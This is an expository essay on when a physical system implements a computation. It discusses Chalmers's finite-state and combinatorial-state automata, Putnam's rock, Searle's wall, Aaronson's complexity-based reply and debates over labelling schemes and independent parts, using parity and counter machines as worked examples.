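# Causal and computational complexity, and whether a running system can be verified to implement an algorithm

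## Computations, physical systems and the question of implementation

A physical system implements a formal computation when it carries that computation out. A pocket calculator implements a procedure for addition, and a laptop implements a word processor, a clock and many other programs at once. The computation is a mathematical object defined by states and rules, while the calculator is a physical object whose parts cause one another to change. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians developed the mathematical theory of computation in the 1930s, but that theory does not explain how physical systems implement computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that it is unclear how a concrete system can perform something defined by an abstract formalism. Philosophers and computer scientists have given competing answers, which differ mostly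 in how closely they require the workings of the device to match the structure of the computation.

### Functions, algorithms and programs

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. The greatest-common-divisor function, for example, pairs 12 and 42 with 6, the largest number that divides both. The function doesn't specify how to compute the output from the input.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes two procedures for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both of which go back to Euclid. The first divides the larger number by the smaller. If there is no remainder, the smaller number is the answer; otherwise the procedure repeats with the smaller number and the remainder. Dividing 42 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is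 6. The second procedure, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. It takes 12 and 42 to 12 and 30, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. The two procedures reach the same result through different sequences of numbers and in different numbers of steps.

A program is an algorithm written in a particular language. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who teaches a class one algorithm and asks the students to program it independently. The students write many different programs, and Yanofsky proposes that the algorithm is the set of all programs that express it.

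The boundaries of that set are less clear, and Yanofsky admits that drawing them is subjective. Blass and colleagues go further and argue that no precise rule could group programs by algorithm the way people intuitively do. Euclid's two procedures are one of their examples. Someone could reasonably reply that repeated subtraction is just a slow way of dividing. If both procedures run on a Turing machine (a formal device that reads and writes symbols on a tape), with numbers written as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the procedures disappears.

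The question of which algorithm a device implements may have no sharp answer without a formal description at a definite level of detail. A formal machine, which consists of a set of states and a rule for moving between them, is one such description. Blass and colleagues count two of these machines as the same only if they have the same states, starting states and transitions. This test is exact, though they consider it too fine-grained for many purposes.

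### Two machines that report odd and even

The simplest formal machine in the debate is the finite-state automaton, or FSA. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, specifies one by listing its inputs, its internal states and its outputs, together with rules of the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′).

Under each rule, a machine in state S that receives input I moves to state S′ and produces output O′. There is one rule for every pair of state and input. Each state is a label with no parts.

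A parity machine is a finite-state automaton (FSA) whose output shows whether it has received an odd number of 1s. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. An input of 1 switches the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. After each input, the machine outputs 0 if it is now in Even and 1 if in Odd.

| State | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | stays in Even, outputs 0 | goes to Odd, outputs 1 |
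| Odd | stays in Odd, outputs 1 | goes to Even, outputs 0 |

The philosopher Ned Block made this automaton a stock example. In *What is functionalism?* (Block 1996), he points out a small flaw in his first table. If the first input is a 0, the machine's output wrongly indicates an odd number of 1s. A machine whose output indicates the state it has just entered avoids this mistake.

A machine with four states, C0 to C3, counts the 1s in its input modulo 4, starting again from zero after three. After each input it outputs the lowest binary digit of its count, which is 0 for C0 and C2 and 1 for C1 and C3.

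| State | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | stays in C0, outputs 0 | goes to C1, outputs 1 |
| C1 | stays in C1, outputs 1 | goes to C2, outputs 0 |
| C2 | stays in C2, outputs 0 | goes to C3, outputs 1 |
| C3 | stays in C3, outputs 1 | goes to C0, outputs 0 |

If both machines receive the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the parity machine goes from Even through Odd, Even, Even and Odd, and outputs 1, 0, 0, 1. The counter goes from C0 through C1, C2, C2 and C3, and its outputs are the same. The two machines will agree on every other sequence too, because the lowest binary digit of a number is 1 exactly when the number is odd, and the counter still goes from odd to even when it resets from 3 to 0.

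The counter nevertheless tracks something that the parity machine does not. It is in C2 after two 1s and in C0 after four, but no output, then or later, reveals the difference. If the count is written as two binary digits, the low digit switches whenever a 1 arrives, so it is a parity machine by itself. The high digit holds the extra information. It switches when a 1 arrives while the low digit is already 1, and nothing else in the machine depends on it.

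Computer scientists normally use "computational complexity" for the time or memory that a computation needs as its inputs grow. In the debate over implementation, it means the richness of the formal description, in states, transitions and components. On this measure the counter is the more complex machine, with four states and eight rules against two states and four rules, although each machine takes one step per input. Causal complexity is the amount of structure in a physical device's causal relations. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, argues that the two kinds of complexity need not match if one defines implementation, as he does, through bisimulation, a relation under which each of two systems can match every step of the other.

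### From physical states to formal ones

Suppose an engineer builds the parity machine as a small circuit that holds a voltage. The voltage can take any value in a continuous range, but the formal machine has only two states, so the engineer has to group the values. For example, anything below one volt might count as Even and anything above four volts as Odd. Some grouping is nearly always necessary, because ordinary physics gives a system uncountably many states, far more than a computational description does. Each state of the formal machine therefore corresponds to a type of physical state, which covers a great many exact conditions of the device.

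Chalmers builds his definition on such a grouping. A physical system P implements an FSA if there is a mapping *f* from P's internal states, inputs and outputs to those of the FSA that meets a condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′). Whenever P is in a physical state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this must reliably cause P to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = S′ and produce an output *o*′ with *f*(*o*′) = O′. The engineer's circuit must therefore meet four conditions, one for each cell of the parity table. For example, a low voltage and a 1-pulse must cause a high voltage and an output of 1.

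An example from Block shows why the words "reliably cause" matter so much here. Someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits a moment, and shouts "one" again. The bucket is in one exact physical condition at the first shout and a slightly different one at the second, and each time it exchanges a little heat with its surroundings. If we pair the earlier condition with Even, the later one with Odd, and the two exchanges of heat with the outputs 1 and 0, then the bucket has gone through exactly the steps that a parity machine goes through on two 1s.

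The pairing fits what happened in the bucket, but that does not make the bucket a parity checker, because the parity table also covers inputs that did not arrive. The table has an entry for a 0 arriving in Even, and nothing about the water ensures that a shout of "zero" would have left the bucket in a condition of the Even type. Statements about what would have happened in other circumstances are counterfactuals, and Block requires a genuine realization of a machine to satisfy the ones implicit in its table. The engineer's circuit meets this requirement because it would have held its voltage if a 0 had come in, even if no 0 ever does.

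Causal accounts of implementation add the requirement that there be causal relations between the system's own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun, and a two-state machine that alternates forever between 0 and 1. If the rock's successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, it appears to run the machine. But a rock at the same temperature in the evening might well cool instead, so the counterfactuals fail. The rock also fails the causal requirement, because the sun causes each change in temperature, not the temperature before it.

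A system's causal structure is the pattern of which states or parts bring about which others, including what would happen in states the system never reaches. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of intervention. It counts a system as implementing a computation only if disturbing the system's mechanisms systematically changes its later states. A system does not qualify if it merely passes through a sequence of states that someone can map onto a computation afterwards. For the circuit, this suggests testing whether the output is 0 when the voltage is forced high and a 1 is sent in.

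### What makes it true, and how anyone could know

All of this concerns what makes it true that a device implements a computation. How anyone could find out whether it does is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because it is often natural to explain what a claim means by describing a test for it.

If the engineer's circuit and a circuit built as the four-state counter were sealed in identical boxes, each with one input and one output, a person could not tell from the inputs and outputs alone, however long they tested the boxes, whether either circuit goes through four types of state in the counter's order. On Chalmers's definition, there is still a fact about whether it does. Looking inside or probing the wires would help answer that question, but would not help settle a dispute over the definition. Two people could know everything about the physics of both boxes and still disagree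 over whether the counter circuit also implements the parity machine, if one requires a one-to-one match of states and the other does not.

Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates three questions: under what conditions a physical system implements a computational structure, which process the system performs (adding or multiplying, for instance), and what distinguishes things that compute from things that do not. She thinks that much of the philosophical dispute comes from people answering one of these questions while believing they are answering another.

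Computer science has long relied on proof to check some parts of a system and testing to check others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computing system as a stack of levels that runs from the specification (the exact statement of what the system should do) through the algorithm, the program and the machine code to the physical execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it. Mathematical proof can establish that the non-physical levels match each other, but only testing can establish that the physical execution matches the code. For example, a few lines of reasoning about odd and even numbers prove that the tables for the parity machine and the counter always give the same outputs, but no reasoning about tables can prove that the circuit in the box follows either of them.

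Trained neural networks make both problems harder because training produces them without anyone writing an algorithm for them to follow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from the philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement an algorithm, and addresses it with deep networks as the main example. Experimenters need to know what would count as finding an algorithm inside a network before they can look for one.

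### Why theories of mind depend on the answer

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, meaning what causes them, what they cause, and how they interact. In Block's deliberately crude example, pain is the state that is caused by sitting on a tack and that causes anxiety and a cry of "ouch". He uses the parity machine to explain the idea. Being in one of its states is just standing in the relations that the table lists, and gears could stand in those relations as well as transistors could. By the same reasoning, a creature without neurons could be in pain. Williams distinguishes functionalism from computationalism, the thesis that the brain's functional organisation is computational, because a person can hold either without the other. But a functionalist still needs an account of when a physical system realizes a set of causal roles, and that account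 should exclude the bucket.

Computational sufficiency is the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers argues for it from two premises. The first is that a computation specifies a pattern of causal organisation, which everything that implements the computation shares. The second is that mental properties depend on that pattern alone, setting aside whatever the environment contributes. Flying and digestion depend on more than causal organisation, since an aeroplane on the ground can keep all its internal causal connections without flying, and digestion needs particular chemistry. Chalmers doubts that a causal role could define conscious experience, but he argues that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. A critic can dispute the second premise without a theory of implementation, but whether the first is true depends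 on how implementation is defined. If a device can implement a computation without sharing the causal structure of other devices that implement it, the computation doesn't guarantee the pattern that the mind is supposed to depend on. A definition that is too easy to satisfy would cause a more serious problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system implements every finite-state automaton. If he is right, and implementing some such automaton is enough for a mind, then rocks and buckets of water have minds.

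## The argument that every physical system implements every computation

Putnam's conclusion depends on a weak definition of implementation, which philosophers call the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel states it formally in *Computation in Context*. As in Chalmers's definition, someone groups the system's physical states into types and assigns each type to a formal state. The system then implements the machine if, whenever it is in a state whose type is assigned to m₁ and the machine's rule leads from m₁ to m₂, it goes on to a state whose type is assigned to m₂.

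The definition lets people group the physical states in any way, and it covers only what the system actually does. A triviality argument uses this kind of freedom to show that nearly everything implements nearly every computation.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam published his proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns automata without inputs, in which each state leads to the next. Chalmers quotes the proof at length and reconstructs it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

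The proof starts from the physical claim that no ordinary open system is ever in exactly the same total state twice. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks in its surroundings put it in a slightly different state at each moment. Chalmers accepts this and points out that even if a few systems did return to an earlier state, a proof about all the others would still be remarkable.

Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. Since no exact state recurs, the seven sets do not overlap. Putnam's example automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it must go through ABABABA. (The parity machine would alternate in the same way if it received a 1 every minute.) Putnam defines a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever its exact state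 is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b*, which covers s₂, s₄ and s₆ in the same way.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of exact states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Physical state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Formal state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If we assign *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock has run the automaton. The same recipe works for any other automaton without inputs. We write down the states it would go through, label each minute with the corresponding state, and merge the sets that have the same label.

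Putnam also argued that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. Suppose a mathematically omniscient being knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment, and knows the conditions at the rock's surface from then on. The being could work out the rock's exact state and everything that follows, including the change to *b*.

Many readers will object that *a* and *b* are not proper physical states, since each groups conditions with nothing in common. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He also rejects the objection that the states change with time, because although Putnam uses the clock to pick out the sets, each set is a fixed collection of exact states.

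John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), with much less argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program. He inferred that physics does not determine what an object computes and that observers assign computations to objects. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* describes a construction for the wall by the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which someone records the contents of a real computer's registers at each step while it runs WordStar, then labels parts of the wall to match the record.

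### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go from *a* to *b* on that occasion. Implementation requires what he calls a strong conditional: if the system were in *a*, however it got there, it would go on to *b*. He argues by analogy that nobody would call gravity a law if two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual circumstances.

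The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions that it made. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have entered exact states that Putnam never assigned to *b*. The omniscient being can rule this out only because it knows what will reach the rock's surface during the following minute. Chalmers thinks it should not be allowed to use that information, because the state in one minute is supposed to bring about the state in the next, and specifying all the later influences as well nearly determines the later state.

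Like the bucket of water, the rock has nothing that corresponds to transitions outside the run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with C leading to D and D leading to A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever, so Putnam's recipe never assigns a physical state to C or D. Someone could pick unused states of the rock to stand for them, but nothing would make the state for C lead to the state for D. Chalmers therefore requires a strong conditional for every transition in the machine's table. Putnam matched only a trace, the record of a single run, and quite different machines can produce the same trace.

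Putnam had replied to a related complaint about counterfactuals by saying that they depend on how similar one possible world is to another, which is vaguer than the notion they are supposed to clarify. Strong conditionals avoid this difficulty because they cover all, or nearly all, of the situations in which the system is in the state, however far-fetched. Scheutz raises the more practical worry that even a PC doesn't follow its program in a strong magnetic field. Chalmers allows an exception for extraordinary circumstances, which covers the magnetic field, but someone still has to decide which circumstances are extraordinary.

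### A clock, a dial and a memory

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument by considering systems that contain a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with as many positions as needed that stays wherever someone sets it, and marks on a rock would do. Chalmers proved that every system with both parts implements every automaton without inputs, even when implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold.

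For the automaton with states A to D, [2, 1] stands for the condition in which the clock is in its second state and the dial is at position 1. With the dial at 1, the successive conditions [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1], [4, 1] map to A, B, A, B, and so on. With the dial at 2, [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2], [4, 2] map to C, D, A, B, and so on. The clock guarantees each transition, so if the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the system would have gone through C and then D. The clock must never run out of states, but Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems contain something suitable.

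Chalmers took this to show that automata without inputs are far too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so every possible history is a single sequence of states that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through such a sequence. People who cannot see, hear or move still have minds, but he does not count them as systems without inputs, because a signal to the visual cortex would still change what happened next, even if damaged eyes never send one.

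Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, since it does not give the right responses. But he claimed that a system which does give the right responses implements every automaton that would give them. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. A clock and a dial cannot support this claim, because the clock moves to the same next state whatever the input.

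Chalmers repaired this argument too, by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For the parity circuit, the engineer could attach a paper strip on which a pen writes each input. Any strip with two 1s on it stands for the counter's state C2, any strip with four 1s stands for C0, and so on. Whichever input comes next, the longer strip stands for the state that the counter's table requires. The circuit supplies the correct outputs, because the two machines always give the same reports. The parity circuit with a strip of paper therefore seems to implement the four-state counter, although no part of it counts to four. It doesn't need a dial, because the counter can reach all its states from C0.

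Chalmers used a more extreme pair of machines, one of which outputs 0 on every input. The other exhaustively calculates whether its input number is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and whatever the result. Both machines behave identically, so the simple one would implement the primality tester if it had a dial and a strip of paper. Chalmers found this very counterintuitive, but in 1996 he thought he had to accept it. By the same reasoning, two people who behaved alike and carried video cameras and dials would implement the same automata, whatever went on in their heads.

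In 2012, Chalmers conceded that the input-memory construction fails, because the memory does not cause the output. An automaton's table specifies outputs as well as next states, and the state must help cause the output. In the engineer's device, the original circuit produces every output and would still do so if someone removed the strip.

A simple experiment would expose the false counter. Suppose it has received a single 1, so the strip has one 1 on it and the circuit is in Odd. Someone then writes a second 1 there by hand. The strip now stands for C2, in which an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the circuit is still in Odd and outputs 1. This kind of experiment would not expose the false primality tester, because its output remains 0 whatever is written on its strip, and a real tester would also output 0 in every state. Only the requirement that the state cause the output, rather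 than merely accompany it, excludes this case.

That requirement is hard to word. Chalmers considered something like it in 1996 but hesitated, because a genuine primality tester that always outputs 0 also performs calculations that make no difference to its output. The high digit in the four-state counter makes no difference to the output either, so requiring every part of a state to affect the output would exclude real counters along with false ones. A defender of the construction could also assign the counter's states to joint states of the circuit and the strip, ignoring combinations that arise only when someone tampers with the strip. These joint states do cause the outputs. Chalmers's main response was to replace undivided states with those of combinatorial-state automata, which have several components that must correspond to separate parts of the system.

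### Mappings that do the computing

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a different reply, based on complexity theory. It discusses a waterfall that takes each of *n* initial states, s₁ to sₙ, to a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*. If someone labels each sᵢ with *i* and each tᵢ with σ(*i*), the waterfall computes σ, which could represent a way of choosing chess moves. This labelling covers every initial state in the set, so Chalmers's objection about missing transitions does not rule it out.

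Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to encode a position as an initial state of the water, wait, and read a good move off the final state. But the labels on the final states already contain the moves, so whoever worked them out has solved the chess problem without the waterfall. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory.

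Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining completeness. A problem is complete for a class if a program that can consult a solver for it can solve every other problem in the class. If the program could solve those problems without the solver, every problem in the class would count as complete and the definition would be worthless. Theorists therefore restrict the program, for example to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson would restrict mappings in the same way. The claim that a waterfall's behaviour is equivalent to a chess computation has content only if a method too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

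*Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) shows with a formal example that a trivial Turing machine can simulate a universal one, which can run any program, if there is no limit on the encoder that prepares its input or the decoder that interprets its result. The decoder in this example is as complex as the universal machine. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone who had the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the right image. On Aaronson's view, the equipment between the rock and the monitor would be doing the computing.

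The argument is convincing for chess, but Aaronson offers it as a conjecture, and it assumes that people describe the waterfall's states in a reasonable code. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors. Aaronson replies that every computational problem involves a choice of code, and that a code with chess solutions built into it changes the problem. His reply seems right, but it doesn't define "reasonable".

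The test is also less useful for small machines. A program with logarithmic memory can compute parity by itself, since it needs to remember only one bit, so someone would have to choose a stricter limit to distinguish the engineer's circuit from a bucket of water. Another difficulty is that complexity theory compares problems as their inputs grow, whereas ordinary chess has a fixed board. Aaronson acknowledges that perfect play on it would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which formally counts as a constant. He answers that results about growing inputs have usually been a good guide in practice.

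The argument concerns what a mapping explains, so a supporter of the simple mapping account can agree that the waterfall is useless to a chess player and still claim that it implements the chess program.

### Living with the result

The philosopher Paul Schweizer took roughly this position in 2019. Three claims cannot all be true: that a bucket of water has no mind, that it implements whatever computation the brain does, and that implementing this computation is enough for a mind. Most philosophers reject the second claim, but Schweizer accepts it and rejects the third. He notes that geologists have no neat condition for when a mass of rock counts as a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds, which shade off gradually from apes to amoebas. Scientists start with abilities that need explaining, such as using language or planning. A bucket has none, so it doesn't matter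 which computations it implements.

Schweizer still wants psychologists to prefer mappings that follow the causal path from real inputs to real outputs and predict what the brain will do next. Chalmers's causal conditions on implementation therefore become conditions on a good explanation. This suits an engineer, who has no need to interpret a bucket as a computer. But Schweizer also denies that there is any deep fact about which computation a system really performs, so for him the parity circuit would also implement the counter, under some mapping of little use. His case against computational sufficiency is also incomplete. The example of tectonic plates shows that some sciences manage without sufficient conditions, but it doesn't show that minds have none. He also leaves aside conscious experience, where a yes-or-no answer seems most natural.

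Curtis-Trudel also accepts that every sufficiently complex system implements every computation, but denies that this makes computation trivial. He compares it with counting. In an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, a pile of cards numbers fifty-two if we count cards, but one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question "how many cards?" specifies what to count. Curtis-Trudel argues that a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and gives each type a formal value. For example, a circuit might output 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, and "or" if those labels are swapped.

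Once the scheme is fixed, finding out what the circuit computes requires an experiment. Fixing the scheme also makes it possible again to explain a system's behavior by the algorithm it runs. For example, a laptop may take time proportional to *n*² to sort a list of *n* items because it runs a slow sorting method and not a faster one. This would explain nothing if the laptop ran both methods, but relative to the engineers' scheme it runs only one. Engineers have good reasons for their scheme, since they design chips to settle near one of two voltages.

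Fixing a scheme is not enough, however. Curtis-Trudel says that Putnam's labels also allow predictions about the rock, such as that it will be in state A after state B. But writing those labels requires already knowing which states the rock will go through. Copeland, who introduced the term "labelling scheme", excluded such cases by requiring that the scheme not be constructed after the event and that it support the right counterfactuals.

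Scheutz devised a way to label a wall's states that was meant to satisfy both. He treats the conditions at the wall's surface during each interval as the next input, and labels the wall's interior during the following interval with whatever state the automaton's table requires. The rule is set in advance for any input, but it assigns labels only for the input string that actually arrives, so Scheutz can say only that the counterfactual condition holds vacuously. The interior would receive the required label however it changed, so the label carries no information about the wall. A useful scheme has to identify states by something people can measure without consulting the automaton's table, such as voltage. Scheutz concluded that philosophers still needed a better theory of implementation, not that his example vindicated Searle.

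Labelling schemes can rescue computational explanation in this way, but they help computational sufficiency much less. If having a mind depends on implementing a computation, and a system implements one only relative to a scheme that investigators choose for their own purposes, then whether the system has a mind also depends on their purposes. Curtis-Trudel takes no position on whether some schemes are privileged in a deeper sense. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* takes the opposite approach and separates interpretation, which observers can do in many ways, from implementation, which the system's causal organisation limits. Such limits do not settle the dispute in every case, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that a stronger triviality argument has appeared for neural networks. But anyone who holds that the right computation is enough for a mind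 needs such limits, because without them whether a rock has a mind would depend on how its states are labelled.

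## Implementation as shared causal structure

Chalmers looks for these limits in how a system's parts affect one another. He holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The states of a finite-state automaton (FSA) have no parts, so they provide little structure to mirror. His main definition therefore uses the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of component values, each with its own rule for how it changes.

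### The counter in two parts

Written as a CSA, the four-state counter has states of the form [H, L], where H and L are the high and low binary digits of the count. C0 becomes [0, 0], C1 becomes [0, 1], C2 becomes [1, 0] and C3 becomes [1, 1]. The low digit and the input determine which digits change.

| L now | Input | L next | H next | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unchanged | 0 |
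| 0 | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | unchanged | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | switches | 0 |

According to Chalmers, a physical system P implements a CSA M under these conditions:

- P's internal states divide into components [s¹, s², …], each of which corresponds to an independent element of P. The natural way to ensure independence is to give each component its own physical region.
- A mapping *f* takes the physical states of each component to values of the matching component of M. Similar mappings cover the inputs and outputs.
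- Take any rule of M, ([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, S², …]) → ([S′¹, S′², …], [O¹, …, Oˡ]). Whenever P's inputs and components map to the left side of the rule, this reliably causes P to enter a state and produce an output that map to the right side.

Suppose the engineer builds the counter from two circuits on different parts of a board. In each circuit, a low voltage stands for 0 and a high voltage for 1. The mapping must apply to each circuit separately, so the voltage in the H circuit alone determines H.

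The condition on rules covers eight cases, since the counter has four states and two possible inputs. It amounts to a set of conditionals for each circuit. The L circuit must switch when a 1 arrives and hold its voltage when a 0 arrives, which makes four conditionals. The H circuit must satisfy eight, because its next voltage depends on its own voltage, the L circuit's voltage and the input. For example, if H is 0, L is 1 and a 1 arrives, the H circuit must go to 1. Four more conditionals determine the output. All are strong conditionals, so they must hold even when the engineer sets the voltages by hand.

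Without the requirement of separate regions, a system could implement a CSA without having separate parts. Imagine a single wire that can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3 volts. Each input of 1 raises it by a volt, and from 3 volts it returns to 0. With suitable outputs, the wire implements the four-state counter as an FSA. Someone could also read two digits from the voltage by saying that H is 1 at 2 or 3 volts and that L is 1 at 1 or 3 volts. Every line of the table above would then hold, although the wire has no separate parts that could influence each other. Chalmers shows that without some condition of independence, any system that implements an FSA would also implement every CSA that turns into that FSA when someone treats its lists as single labels.

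Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) makes the same point with arithmetic. If we write [H, L] as the number 2ᴴ × 3ᴸ, the counter's four states become 1, 3, 2 and 6. An FSA with those four numbers as its states has the same transitions as the CSA. The two descriptions differ only in what they require of the physical parts, so Sprevak regards the independence condition as the most important element of Chalmers's account.

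Large CSAs are very hard to satisfy. Chalmers considers one with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so a system must get at least that many transitions right, and each transition has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would get them all right is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. For the counter, the same calculation gives one in 65,536 if we ignore the outputs. But these odds apply to states chosen without looking at the table. The author of a triviality argument chooses states to fit the table, so the odds count against the argument only if the definition also restricts that choice.

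### Recombining the parts

A clock with a dial fails the definition because the input does not affect it. It still fails if we remove the input. Suppose the counter receives a 1 at every step, so we can describe it as a machine without inputs that cycles through [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. Both digits have to change, but the dial stays where someone set it, even though the clock and dial can occupy separate regions.

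The parity circuit with its strip of paper fails because the strip changes in the same way whatever state the circuit is in, whereas in a real counter the change in the high digit depends on the low digit. Suppose the circuit stands for L and the strip for H, so that a strip with two or three 1s means that H is 1, and the pattern repeats every four 1s. This gives the right digits for every sequence of inputs. But if we put a strip with two 1s next to a circuit in Odd, together they stand for [1, 1], from which an input of 1 should lead to [0, 0]. The circuit switches to Even, as it should, but the strip gains a third 1 and still stands for an H of 1.

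Chalmers found a way around this obstacle himself. Suppose each part is a memory that, at every step, copies the contents of all the parts and adds the latest input. Each part then records the whole system's previous state. Someone can label each part with whatever value the table requires, and the labels remain correct even if an experimenter mixes parts with different histories.

If such a system has three parts, each memory triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could implement a CSA in this way, but he still thought a good definition should exclude such cases. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, or causal relevance for each component, and left the details open.

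### Clocks that keep time together

Much smaller systems seem to raise a similar problem. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very like the ones Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. The construction puts a clock and a dial in every region and keeps them synchronised. For the counter that receives a constant stream of 1s, two clocks are enough.

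| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of H according to clock 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of L according to clock 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The clocks occupy separate regions, each has its own labels, and together they reliably go through the counter's four states in order. An automaton with several separate sequences of states would also need a dial beside each clock, with all the dials in the same position. As long as everything stays synchronized, the system satisfies the definition as written.

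Chalmers replied to this and other criticisms in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012). He first answers that the parts must be recombinable, so the conditionals must hold for every combination of the parts' physical states. Suppose someone moves clock 1 forward to tick 1 and leaves clock 2 at tick 0. Both clocks stand for 0, so the next state should be [0, 1]. Clock 1 instead moves to tick 2, which stands for 1, because clock 2 has no influence on it.

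Every real computer depends on background conditions. The engineer's counter needs a power supply, and its two circuits may need a shared timing signal. Someone might defend the clocks by calling their synchrony another such condition, so Chalmers has to say which background conditions are acceptable. He could reasonably exclude any condition that restricts how the parts' own states may combine, which would rule out the clocks' synchrony but still allow the power supply.

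Chalmers also considers requiring outputs to be of a particular physical kind, such as pulses on a certain wire, which would prevent anyone from simply relabeling whatever the clocks emit. This helps with the low digit, which determines the counter's output, but a clock could still stand in for the high digit, which never affects the output.

These conditions also don't exclude the ever-growing memories, whose parts recombine without error. Chalmers finally requires that the physical states that stand for formal ones be reasonably natural, meaning that the exact conditions grouped under one label should have something physical in common, as all voltages below one volt do. The records that stand for an H of 1 in a growing memory may look quite different from one another, and they are grouped together because the counter's own table assigns them that value.

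This is a change of position for Chalmers, who declined to use naturalness against Putnam in 1996. The difficulty that put him off remains. Sprevak notes that many respectable physical states group together very different conditions. A rock can have the same thermal energy or electric charge in countless unconnected ways, and a PC may realise one state through signals in different components and places. A standard strict enough to exclude the growing memories might exclude the PC as well. The standard also can't simply be what people find natural, because explaining minds by computation would then already depend on minds.

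### Whether each part needs its own place

Sprevak also argues that implementation does not require separate regions. Two radio signals can carry different values through the same space if they have different frequencies. In the mercury delay lines of early computers, pulses travelled through the same stretch of mercury and could be distinguished only by their timing. A PC can move data between memory locations in the middle of a calculation, using a pointer to keep track of where the data is.

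Chalmers concedes the point. He had raised the PC example in 1996 and proposed a two-stage definition to deal with it. In the first stage, the PC implements a complicated CSA whose components are fixed memory locations, including those that hold the pointers. In the second, a purely mathematical relation connects that CSA to a simpler one, whose components can move around.

If independent parts need not occupy separate regions, some other criterion must distinguish them from mere labels. Recombination is not enough. The wire with four voltages has only one part, yet it can take on all four combinations of H and L, and moving it from 1 volt to 3 changes H without changing L. Radio signals at different frequencies are a better example of independent parts, because separate equipment can detect and alter each one, but this example does not define independence.

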